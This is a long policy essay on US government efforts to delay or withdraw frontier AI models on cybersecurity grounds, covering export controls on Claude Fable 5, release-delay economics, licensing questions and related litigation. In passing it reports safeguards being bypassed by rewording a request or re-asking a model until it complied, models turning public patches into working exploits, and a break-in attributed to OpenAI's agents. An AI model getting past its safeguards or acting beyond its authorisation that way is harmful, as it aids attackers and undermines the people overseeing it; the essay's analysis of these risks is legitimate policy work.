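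The order also raised constitutional doubts, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control listing the technical features that concern it, which would at least let every developer know what was restricted.

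### The bill and the lawsuit

On January 12, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 to give Commerce clearer authority by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend the 2018 act to cover "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep the relevant committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

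The bill's sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres abroad, but its wording is broad enough to cover a model. The bill would not restrict Fable 5 or anything else by itself, because BIS would have to write rules specifying which items needed a licence and for whom. The Senate had not passed it by late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to close the "loophole".

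Opponents of the order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since the House would have had little reason to grant a power that already existed. The bill does suggest this, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power they think an agency already has. BIS's own opinions are better evidence against the order because they show how the agency had read the law.

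Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. Legion was an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 act. It also cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the government from restricting "informational materials". Fable 5 was available again eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, before the court ruled on the order.

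Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler has since said BIS can use such controls again if a developer does not follow the June executive order.

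## The argument for holding back a model on cyber grounds

The Commerce Department's legal power to withdraw Fable 5 is a separate question from whether withdrawing it made anyone safer. The argument for holding back a model on cyber grounds depends on five premises, which Anthropic and US officials have mostly relied on without listing them.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. The model gives attackers real uplift | There is no cyber reason to wait |
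| 2. Safeguards at release cannot contain that uplift | The developer can sell a guarded version to everyone and hold back only the permissive one |
| 3. Defenders use the delay to find and fix flaws | Attacks come later, but against the same flaws |
| 4. No comparable model reaches attackers during the delay | Attackers use the other model while many defenders still wait |
| 5. The gain exceeds the cost to defenders without access, to users and to US competitiveness | The delay does some good but more harm |

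Most of these assumptions can fail in part without removing all the benefit of a delay. If maintainers patch nothing during a 30-day delay, everyone still gets 30 days with fewer attacks. If a rival model appears halfway through, defenders keep the repairs they have already made.

### What attackers gain

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that there is much uplift. He says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and thinks everyone came to believe it because reporters repeated Anthropic's publicity.

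The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its team fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after using Mythos Preview. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports. An older model might have found many of the 271 flaws with the newer techniques.

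Schneier's objection is weaker for exploits. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It later found a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's experiment with newly published patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer of them. The uplift therefore seems to come mostly from turning flaws into attacks, which used to require scarce experts.

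The damage this causes is much harder to estimate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, warned in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, disagreed this autumn, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the model's parameters in April. He wrote that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had since reached about the same level, and that there was little public evidence of harm more than a month after its release.

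Critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, in a wave some people called "Black October", and hackers reportedly stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how the whole industry maintains software.

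The events of October do not settle the argument, because a rise in reported flaws may mean that defenders are finding more of them, as early access is supposed to help them do. Thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before language models existed, and Lambert cites no evidence that a model helped in this case. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, someone with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to open a malicious web page.

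### Whether safeguards can do the job

A developer that can reliably block harmful requests has little reason to keep the whole model from the public. In May, Anthropic thought no company could do this for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but Fable 5's record is better than that suggests. Testers found no universal jailbreak before its launch, Zhipu gave up trying to copy its hacking skills, and Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on it by August. However, Amazon's researchers got past one safeguard just by rewording a request.

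Whether safeguards are good enough also depends on what else attackers could use. Even an intelligence service patient enough to keep trying to get around them will not bother if it can download another model that does the same work and never refuses. Once such a model exists, the safeguards on Fable 5 only have to make it less convenient to use than that model.

The case for holding back open-weight models is much clearer, because their developers lose control of them at release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking exercises, the testers asked again a few times until it complied.

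The premise that safeguards cannot contain the help a model gives attackers is strongest for the open-weight models that the White House left out of its framework. It has weakened for closed models since May, and it is now a better reason to limit permissive versions such as Mythos 5 than to delay guarded ones such as Fable 5.

### How fast defenders repair

Mozilla is the best example of a defender that used early access well. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. All three are large companies that control their own code and employ people to repair it.

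Open-source projects have been much slower. Anthropic has a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported, with figures up to November 2. The figures cover flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
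| Known to be patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws have a known patch, up from 6% in May. False alarms are probably not the main reason the share is so low, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. Most of the possible flaws have never reached anyone who could fix them, because people have to check the reports first, which Anthropic calls the slowest step.

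The two sets of figures allow a rough estimate of the repair rate. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, which left 1,499 open. If every patch since then fixed one of those early flaws, 967 of them would still have been open on November 2. At that rate, maintainers would fix half of the remaining flaws about every 260 days.

Anthropic's own figure in May was much more encouraging, at an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But it published that average only 45 days after the project began, so flaws that take six months to fix could not yet have counted towards it. The estimate of 260 days is biased upwards, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers may reasonably leave minor flaws for later. The true average for serious flaws is probably between the two.

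Attackers can sometimes learn about a flaw from its patch before users receive the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months, but Firefox is open source, so its fixes appear in public code first. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

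Short-staffed small hospitals and utilities may gain little from early access alone. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says such organisations also need tools that fit their work, realistic tests and people who can install the tools. These hospitals and utilities can still use a delay to require a second proof of identity at login, tighten default settings and keep better logs, none of which depends on a patch.

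### How far behind the rivals are

A delay helps only until attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere. Researchers usually estimate how long that takes by testing an open-weight model, finding an older closed model with a similar score, and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this with hacking exercises and simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index of cyber benchmarks. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research from a study that measured how long the tasks would take a human. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability instead of hacking.

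| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Several open models | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, for general ability |

How Chinese models compare with US ones depends heavily on the test. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Lee and Barry put the same model more than six months behind. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% overall on a British and American test in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026),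 in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

By December an open model had caught up with Mythos 5. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI had published Kimi's parameters on November 4, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) adds that Kimi completed the attack on one small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, though ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

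Neither model got through AISI's hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have. These networks, like AISI's earlier ones, had no human defenders, but the results mean that a criminal can now download a model with roughly the ability that Commerce restricted in June.

In June, Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interpreted the Five Eyes warning as an admission that governments could no longer keep these abilities from attackers. Uren was right that the abilities are spreading, but a short delay can still be useful because open models lag about five months behind frontier models. A 30-day review, or even a 90-day one, can finish before an open model catches up, though a restriction meant to last for years would outlast that lag.

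Restricting access might also make the lag longer. In November, a joint report posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, keeping a model from the public deprives rivals of some training material. Kimi's success is consistent with this, because Moonshot had collected millions of answers from Claude. Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, was also on sale for most of the period.

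### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws on the day trusted partners get it, and that maintainers fix half of those still open every 60 days. The share still open after T days is 2^(−T/60). If the developer releases the model to everyone after 30 days, about 707 flaws remain for attackers to find. After 90 days, about 354 remain. Each extra month helps less than the last, since maintainers fix 293 flaws in the first 30 days, 207 in the next 30 and 146 in the 30 after that.

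Now suppose somebody releases an unrestricted rival model on day 45, when 595 flaws are still unfixed. Maintainers will fix another 241 by day 90, but attackers can already use the rival model to look for those flaws. The second half of a 90-day delay therefore adds little protection.

Counting flaw-days helps show whether the repair rate or the date the rival appears matters more. A flaw-day is one flaw left open for one day after attackers get a suitable model. If maintainers fix half of the open flaws every h days, and attackers get a model on day A, the total number of flaw-days is 1,000 × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−A/h). The developer in the table plans to wait 90 days, so A is 90 or the day the rival appears, whichever comes first.

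| Time to fix half of the open flaws | Rival appears | Flaws open when attackers get a model | Flaw-days from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Day 45 | 595 | 51,500 |
| 60 days | Day 15 | 841 | 72,800 |
| 60 days | Day 90 or later | 354 | 30,600 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 354 | 15,300 |
| 120 days | Day 45 | 771 | 133,500 |
| 260 days | Day 45 | 887 | 332,700 |

Repairing flaws twice as fast and delaying the rival from day 45 to day 90 each leave 354 flaws open when attackers start. Maintainers keep working after that, and at the faster rate they clear the remaining flaws in half the time. Faster repair therefore cuts flaw-days, the total days that flaws stay open after attackers start, by 70%, compared with 41% for the delay.

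Mythos Preview's first partners had it for 211 days before Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If maintainers fixed half of the open flaws every 60 days, 87 of the 1,000 would be left by then. If they fixed half every 260 days, the rate estimated from Anthropic's dashboard, 570 would be left. Paying more engineers to write patches would probably help more than a longer delay.

Waiting also keeps the model from many defenders, which the table leaves out. Suppose that after a general release, maintainers fix half of the open flaws every 40 days instead of every 60. A developer that releases its model on day 45, as soon as the rival appears, leaves attackers about 34,300 flaw-days. If it waits until day 90, the figure rises to about 41,300, because many defenders work without the model for 45 days while attackers have an equivalent one.

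Real flaws are less uniform than those in the example. Maintainers probably fix the most dangerous ones first, which would make a short delay more valuable than it appears in the table. Some flaws never get fixed because the company that sold the equipment no longer exists, and programmers add new ones every day.

### What waiting costs

Holding back a model most directly harms defenders who are not on the list of trusted partners. Axios reported that safeguards on leading US models prevented Hugging Face from using them to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. A delayed release would create a similar problem for any defender who needs the newest model.

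Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. Both have a point. Hugging Face and many security firms employ engineers who can run a downloaded model within hours, so they lose a lot from a delay. A small hospital loses less, because it would probably not have used the model in its first month.

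Ordinary users also lose a month of better help with work unrelated to hacking. They lose a lot if the developer keeps the whole model off the market, as happened with GPT-5.6 for most customers, and little if it sells a version with safeguards from the first day.

A more general objection is about competitiveness. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win customers abroad. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, sees a wider danger that the United States, which has bet on having the best models, may be losing ground to cheaper ones that anyone can download.

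A delay shortens the lead that closed models on sale have over open ones. The best of them is about 93 days ahead of the best open model by Raschka's measure of general ability. If American developers had to hold back every new model for 30 days, buyers would lose about a third of that lead, even though the developers' own research might not slow down at all. GPT-5.6's 13-day preview shortened the lead by much less.

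However, the House committees' findings suggest that delays are not the main reason American companies choose Chinese models. The chairs of the two committees attribute the choice to low cost, easy customisation and nearly frontier performance, and say the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the right price. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs' examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

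A company choosing a model for customer service is unlikely to need the newest American one, and other models can be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both solved reliably. Releasing GPT-5.6 two weeks earlier would not have closed that price gap, but a good American open-weight model might. Amazon released one, called Ergo, on December 1. Raschka estimates that it is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

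The chairs compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later spent years removing at public expense. The comparison supports the competitiveness objection in one respect, because if a long restriction did push companies towards Chinese models, they might not switch back when it ended.

Uncertainty may hurt developers more than a delay of known length. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation post published the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do before a broad release. A developer can plan a launch around a fixed 30-day wait, but it cannot easily rent computing power, sign customers or reassure investors when the wait could be two weeks or six months.

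### Short delays, lasting restrictions and recalls

Testing is a better reason for a short delay than fixing flaws. In the worked example, a 13-day delay like the one for GPT-5.6 allows time to fix only 139 of the 1,000 flaws. But testers may find a gap in the model's safeguards that the developer can close before public release.

Theo Bearman, another researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, says outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. He wants agencies to take the full 30 days and to use the model for defence during that time. He also wants the rules to state how developers will act on the results before they release a model more widely. Without such a rule, a company could take part in the review, learn of a serious problem and still release the model on schedule.

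The case for a lasting restriction depends on a lasting lead over open-weight models, and Mythos 5's lead lasted about five months. Supporters can still argue that limiting the permissive version has little effect on ordinary users, since they have the guarded one. The restriction also keeps some attackers under observation, because a criminal who uses Claude leaves records that Anthropic can inspect, unlike one who runs a downloaded copy of Kimi. These are fair reasons to keep vetting users of the newest permissive models, but weaker reasons to keep defenders away from Mythos 5 now that attackers have an equally capable model. A restriction could expire automatically when an open-weight model matches the restricted one in public tests like AISI's.

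Recalling a model that is already on sale is harder to justify than delaying its release. Attackers keep any exploits they have built, and companies that have added the model to their products lose it without warning. A recall therefore needs evidence that nobody had at the launch, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, and some reason to think that withdrawing the model will make a difference. Commerce had a new jailbreak in June. But if Anthropic's later tests are right, other models on sale could do the same work, so removing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

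A narrower recall might have given officials most of the protection they wanted. Fable 5 already passed blocked questions to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every security question there for two weeks and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. This would have spared most of Fable 5's customers, but it would not have satisfied an official who thought foreign intelligence services could get around any filter.

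A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so any testing that could justify withholding the model has to come first. In August, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

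## Whether the voluntary review works as a licence

The White House calls the review in Executive Order 14409 voluntary, while critics on the left and right call it a licence in practice. A developer that holds back a model for a few weeks may have chosen to wait or felt that it had to.

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. For example, a drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine, and must show that the medicine is safe and effective. The FDA then decides whether to approve it. Selling the medicine without approval is a crime. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court. The table shows whether the written review and the two June cases have the same five parts, which are an application, a test to meet, an official decision, a penalty and an appeal.

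| Part of a licence | Review under section 3 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to ask | None | Yes, from June 12, for access by foreigners | None in law, but the White House asked for a limited release |
| Standard | A secret threshold for coverage; no known test for release | None published | None published |
| Decision-maker | The NSA's director, on coverage only | The commerce secretary | OpenAI, according to the White House; officials, according to Axios' source |
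| Penalty for going ahead | None | Civil and criminal penalties | None stated, two weeks after the order against Anthropic |
| Right of appeal | None | No known formal appeal; Anthropic negotiated | None |

The review as written is not a licence requirement, because a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule. The order against Anthropic's models literally was one, though it came after Fable 5's release and under a different law from the review. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. If OpenAI believed it needed approval, officials had most of the power that a licence would give them. But OpenAI lacked the protections a licence gives an applicant, since it had no published standard to meet and no one to appeal to.

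### What sections 3(c) and 5 leave open

In section 3(c) of the order published by the White House, Trump ruled out reading anything "in this section" as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause applies only to section 3, which contains the review, and it does not forbid agencies to use powers they have from other sources. In section 5, Trump confirmed that the order does not affect "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the Commerce Department's power over exports.

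Suppose the NSA cited the June order to demand Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, for 30 days. The developer could point to section 3(c), and the NSA would have to find another legal basis. If Commerce instead sent a letter requiring an export licence for Heron, section 3(c) would not help, and the developer would have to argue that the letter went beyond the export statute, as some lawyers argued about the letter of June 12.

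The developer could not sue the government for breaking section 3(c) itself, because section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights under the order. Trump could also remove section 3(c) at any time.

The White House described the clause more broadly in its fact sheet, which Tech Jack Solutions quotes as saying that "nothing shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, without the words "in this section". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) also applies the clause to the whole order. The difference matters little on its own, since no other section would authorise licensing. Treating a clause that grants no power as a ban is a larger mistake. The law firm Freshfields does this when it writes that the order "explicitly prohibits" mandatory licensing.

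*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also interprets the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but notes that the rest of section 3 lays the groundwork for a mandatory system. Trump did set up much of what such a system would need: a test, an official who applies it, a period of government access and a list of approved users. Congress or a later president with suitable legal authority would mainly have to add a duty to comply and a penalty for not doing so.

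### The case that it is a licence

The Foundation for American Innovation's June 26 essay calls the programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". According to SmarterX, its author is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI. He knew the administration well, but the restrictions affected his future employer. Ball had made the same argument when Trump signed the order, and he thought the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

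Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in August. He wrote, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." He saw the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and thought OpenAI must have had them in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. In October, when the framework's contents remained secret, Conner still called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

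A threat like this can work even if officials are unlikely to carry it out. Suppose a developer must choose between a 13-day delay, like GPT-5.6's, and some risk of an 18-day shutdown, like Fable 5's. If a day of shutdown costs the same as a day of delay, the developer should agree to the delay only when the risk of a shutdown is above 72% (13 ÷ 18). But a shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If that makes a day of shutdown cost five times as much as a day of delay, a risk of just over 14% is enough to justify the delay.

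OpenAI also had to decide without knowing how long a shutdown might last. When OpenAI began its preview on June 26, Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks, and Commerce had not said when access would resume.

Secrecy makes the threat more effective. A developer that knew the standard could make sure its model met it and release it with some confidence, but without a known standard, the safest course is to ask officials first. Customers who want early access have a similar reason to please officials. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to improve their chances of being chosen.

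### Could a developer refuse?

There is also a case that the review does not work as a licence. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* advises developers that they face no immediate mandatory legal barrier, and the White House maintains that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. The known interruptions were also short, and GPT-5.6 is the only model whose developer is known to have delayed a general release at the government's request.

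The number of delays is better evidence than their length, which proves little because a licensing office can work quickly. If the government were really licensing every frontier model, more delays would probably have come to light during the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic released several models. However, officials may have finished their checks before the planned launch dates, and companies have little reason to announce delays that nobody has noticed.

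Some companies also cooperated before there was any threat. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported on June 5 that OpenAI would comply with the order, a week before Commerce acted against Anthropic. According to Just Security, OpenAI even wanted compulsory evaluations, and an executive told Politico that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. Fear therefore cannot explain why OpenAI let officials test its models, but it may explain why the company then limited its customers, which it had not planned to do and called bad news.

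No developer has publicly refused to take part in the review. Anthropic came closest on June 12, when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5. Zvi's newsletter *AI #173* says Dario Amodei explained why he saw no need to do so. Anthropic and the officials disagree about whether that was a refusal, and the model was already on sale, so the case does not show what would happen to a developer that skipped the review.

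No developer is known to have refused the review, but this doesn't show whether it works as a licence, since companies may cooperate because the review burdens them little or because they are afraid to refuse. Stronger evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer declining it, releasing a covered model on schedule and suffering no consequences. But outsiders might not recognise such a case, because the White House does not name the covered models. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that it would not even disclose who had seen the framework.

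There is better evidence that the government still controls early access than that it controls general release. Its list of withheld records includes messages, up to September 17, telling developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early. Approving a company's customers is a kind of licensing, even if anyone can use the guarded version of the model a few weeks later. "De facto licence" therefore seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 preview and of the choice of early users, but it is less clearly right for the ordinary releases since July.

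### Power without a statute

A licence can be a good idea, and many people who object to this one would accept a different one. Conner thinks the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to a president acting under secret rules and without clear authority from Congress.

Just Security points out that Trump invoked no statute in the order, and argues that courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory system without one. But officials need no statute to make a request. A company that agrees has no order to challenge, so no judge reviews the request and officials don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. This makes informal requests attractive to an administration that doubts its legal power.

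The secret rules also make favouritism possible. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting through that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. A president could also demand changes to a model's political answers before its release. There is no evidence that Trump has done either through the review. But the developers and their partners would be best placed to notice, and they depend on the same officials for their next approval.

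### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fear of retaliation comes largely from a dispute that began before Mythos became public. The Pentagon used Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

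On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also mentioned the opposite option, which was to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it comply.

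Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to their military work. He also made the supply-chain designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand and exceeded its authority under one of the two laws. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

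Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. They had kept negotiating a contract with the company after blacklisting it, and were still discussing joint work on Mythos. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

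Neither court ruled on the export controls, and the blacklisting does not prove that they were retaliation too. They look more like a response to alarm about hacking than part of a campaign against one company. Officials had a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and they lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court. Two weeks after acting against Anthropic, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon contract.

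But Anthropic's experience could deter another developer even without proof of a motive. After more than six months of litigation, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other, and it estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. Even a developer confident of winning in court might prefer to wait two weeks before a launch.

Lin's ruling may also help a developer that receives an order like the one of June 12. She held that the Fifth Amendment required some process before the government imposed its penalties, and that officials had shown no urgency that justified skipping it. Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning in June and, by its own account, no details of the threat. The government would have a better argument for urgency in that case, because the model was already in public use.

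### Who gains from secret rules

Just Security argues that informal rules suit the largest developers. Trump told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group, so the leading companies could help write the rules for access to their own best models and then present themselves as responsible partners of the state. Since the order sets no limit on the partner stage, companies and officials could also agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

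This year's events support only part of that argument. The June restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the largest developers, and both lost sales. Most small firms do not build frontier models, so they never need the review. Large developers have a clearer advantage over a small developer that is catching up, because it would have less money to survive an unexpected delay.

Small customers are at a greater disadvantage. A regional bank may not know which office to call about early access, while a large one can pay lobbyists to make its case. Publishing criteria for trusted partners would help small developers and small customers, and would reveal very little to foreign hackers.

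### Free speech

The First Amendment protects speech and publication from government restriction, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance. Some lawyers and commentators want to apply this protection to AI models. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary on what it calls the "ad hoc licensing regime" of June, discusses the lawyer Preston Byrne's argument that models themselves are protected speech.

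The best precedent for that view is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that the rules gave applicants no adequate route to court. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding, but the same complaints apply to the handling of Fable 5.

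The argument is stronger for open-weight models than for Fable 5. A developer that posts a model's parameters online is publishing them, much as the mathematician wanted to publish his work, whereas Anthropic was selling access to a running service. Lutnick's order also formally restricted only foreign users, and foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its own rights or on those of foreign users living in the country.

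A government request can also raise free-speech problems. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of objectionable books. The commission could not ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles after it reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The White House's request to OpenAI would be similar if officials hinted at export controls, but no public account shows that they did. Even if they did, a judge might see a hacking tool as quite different from a book.

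Even if models count as speech, the government could restrict some of them. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to limits on speech, which would require the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would probably count as a compelling interest. A worldwide ban on foreign users would be hard to defend as no broader than necessary, because officials could have asked Anthropic to block only cyber requests.

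*The Once and Future Fable 5* warns that a sweeping free-speech victory could backfire. If courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a model, the government would probably try to control who can obtain the model or stop companies from training it at all. That is a reason to seek a narrow procedural ruling, such as a right to a prompt hearing, rather than a declaration that every model is speech.

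### The defence of secrecy and speed

Supporters of the review reply that secrecy protects the benchmark. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to keep developers from knowing how long a review lasts, what result would lead officials to ask for a delay, or whom to contact if they disagree. The FDA protects companies' trade secrets while publishing its rules for approving medicines, and the NSA could do something similar.

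The other reply is that Congress is too slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only eight weeks before Trump signed the order, and no legislature was likely to pass a good law on frontier models in that time. If the administration had waited for one, it would have had no system for testing the next model. This is a good defence of temporary measures in June, but it is less convincing in December, because officials have had six months to publish their procedures and don't need permission from Congress.

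Officials and companies have accepted that voluntary promises may not be enough. In the "morally binding" accord that Trump signed with technology executives in September, they agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

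## Bills, state laws and company pledges on model release

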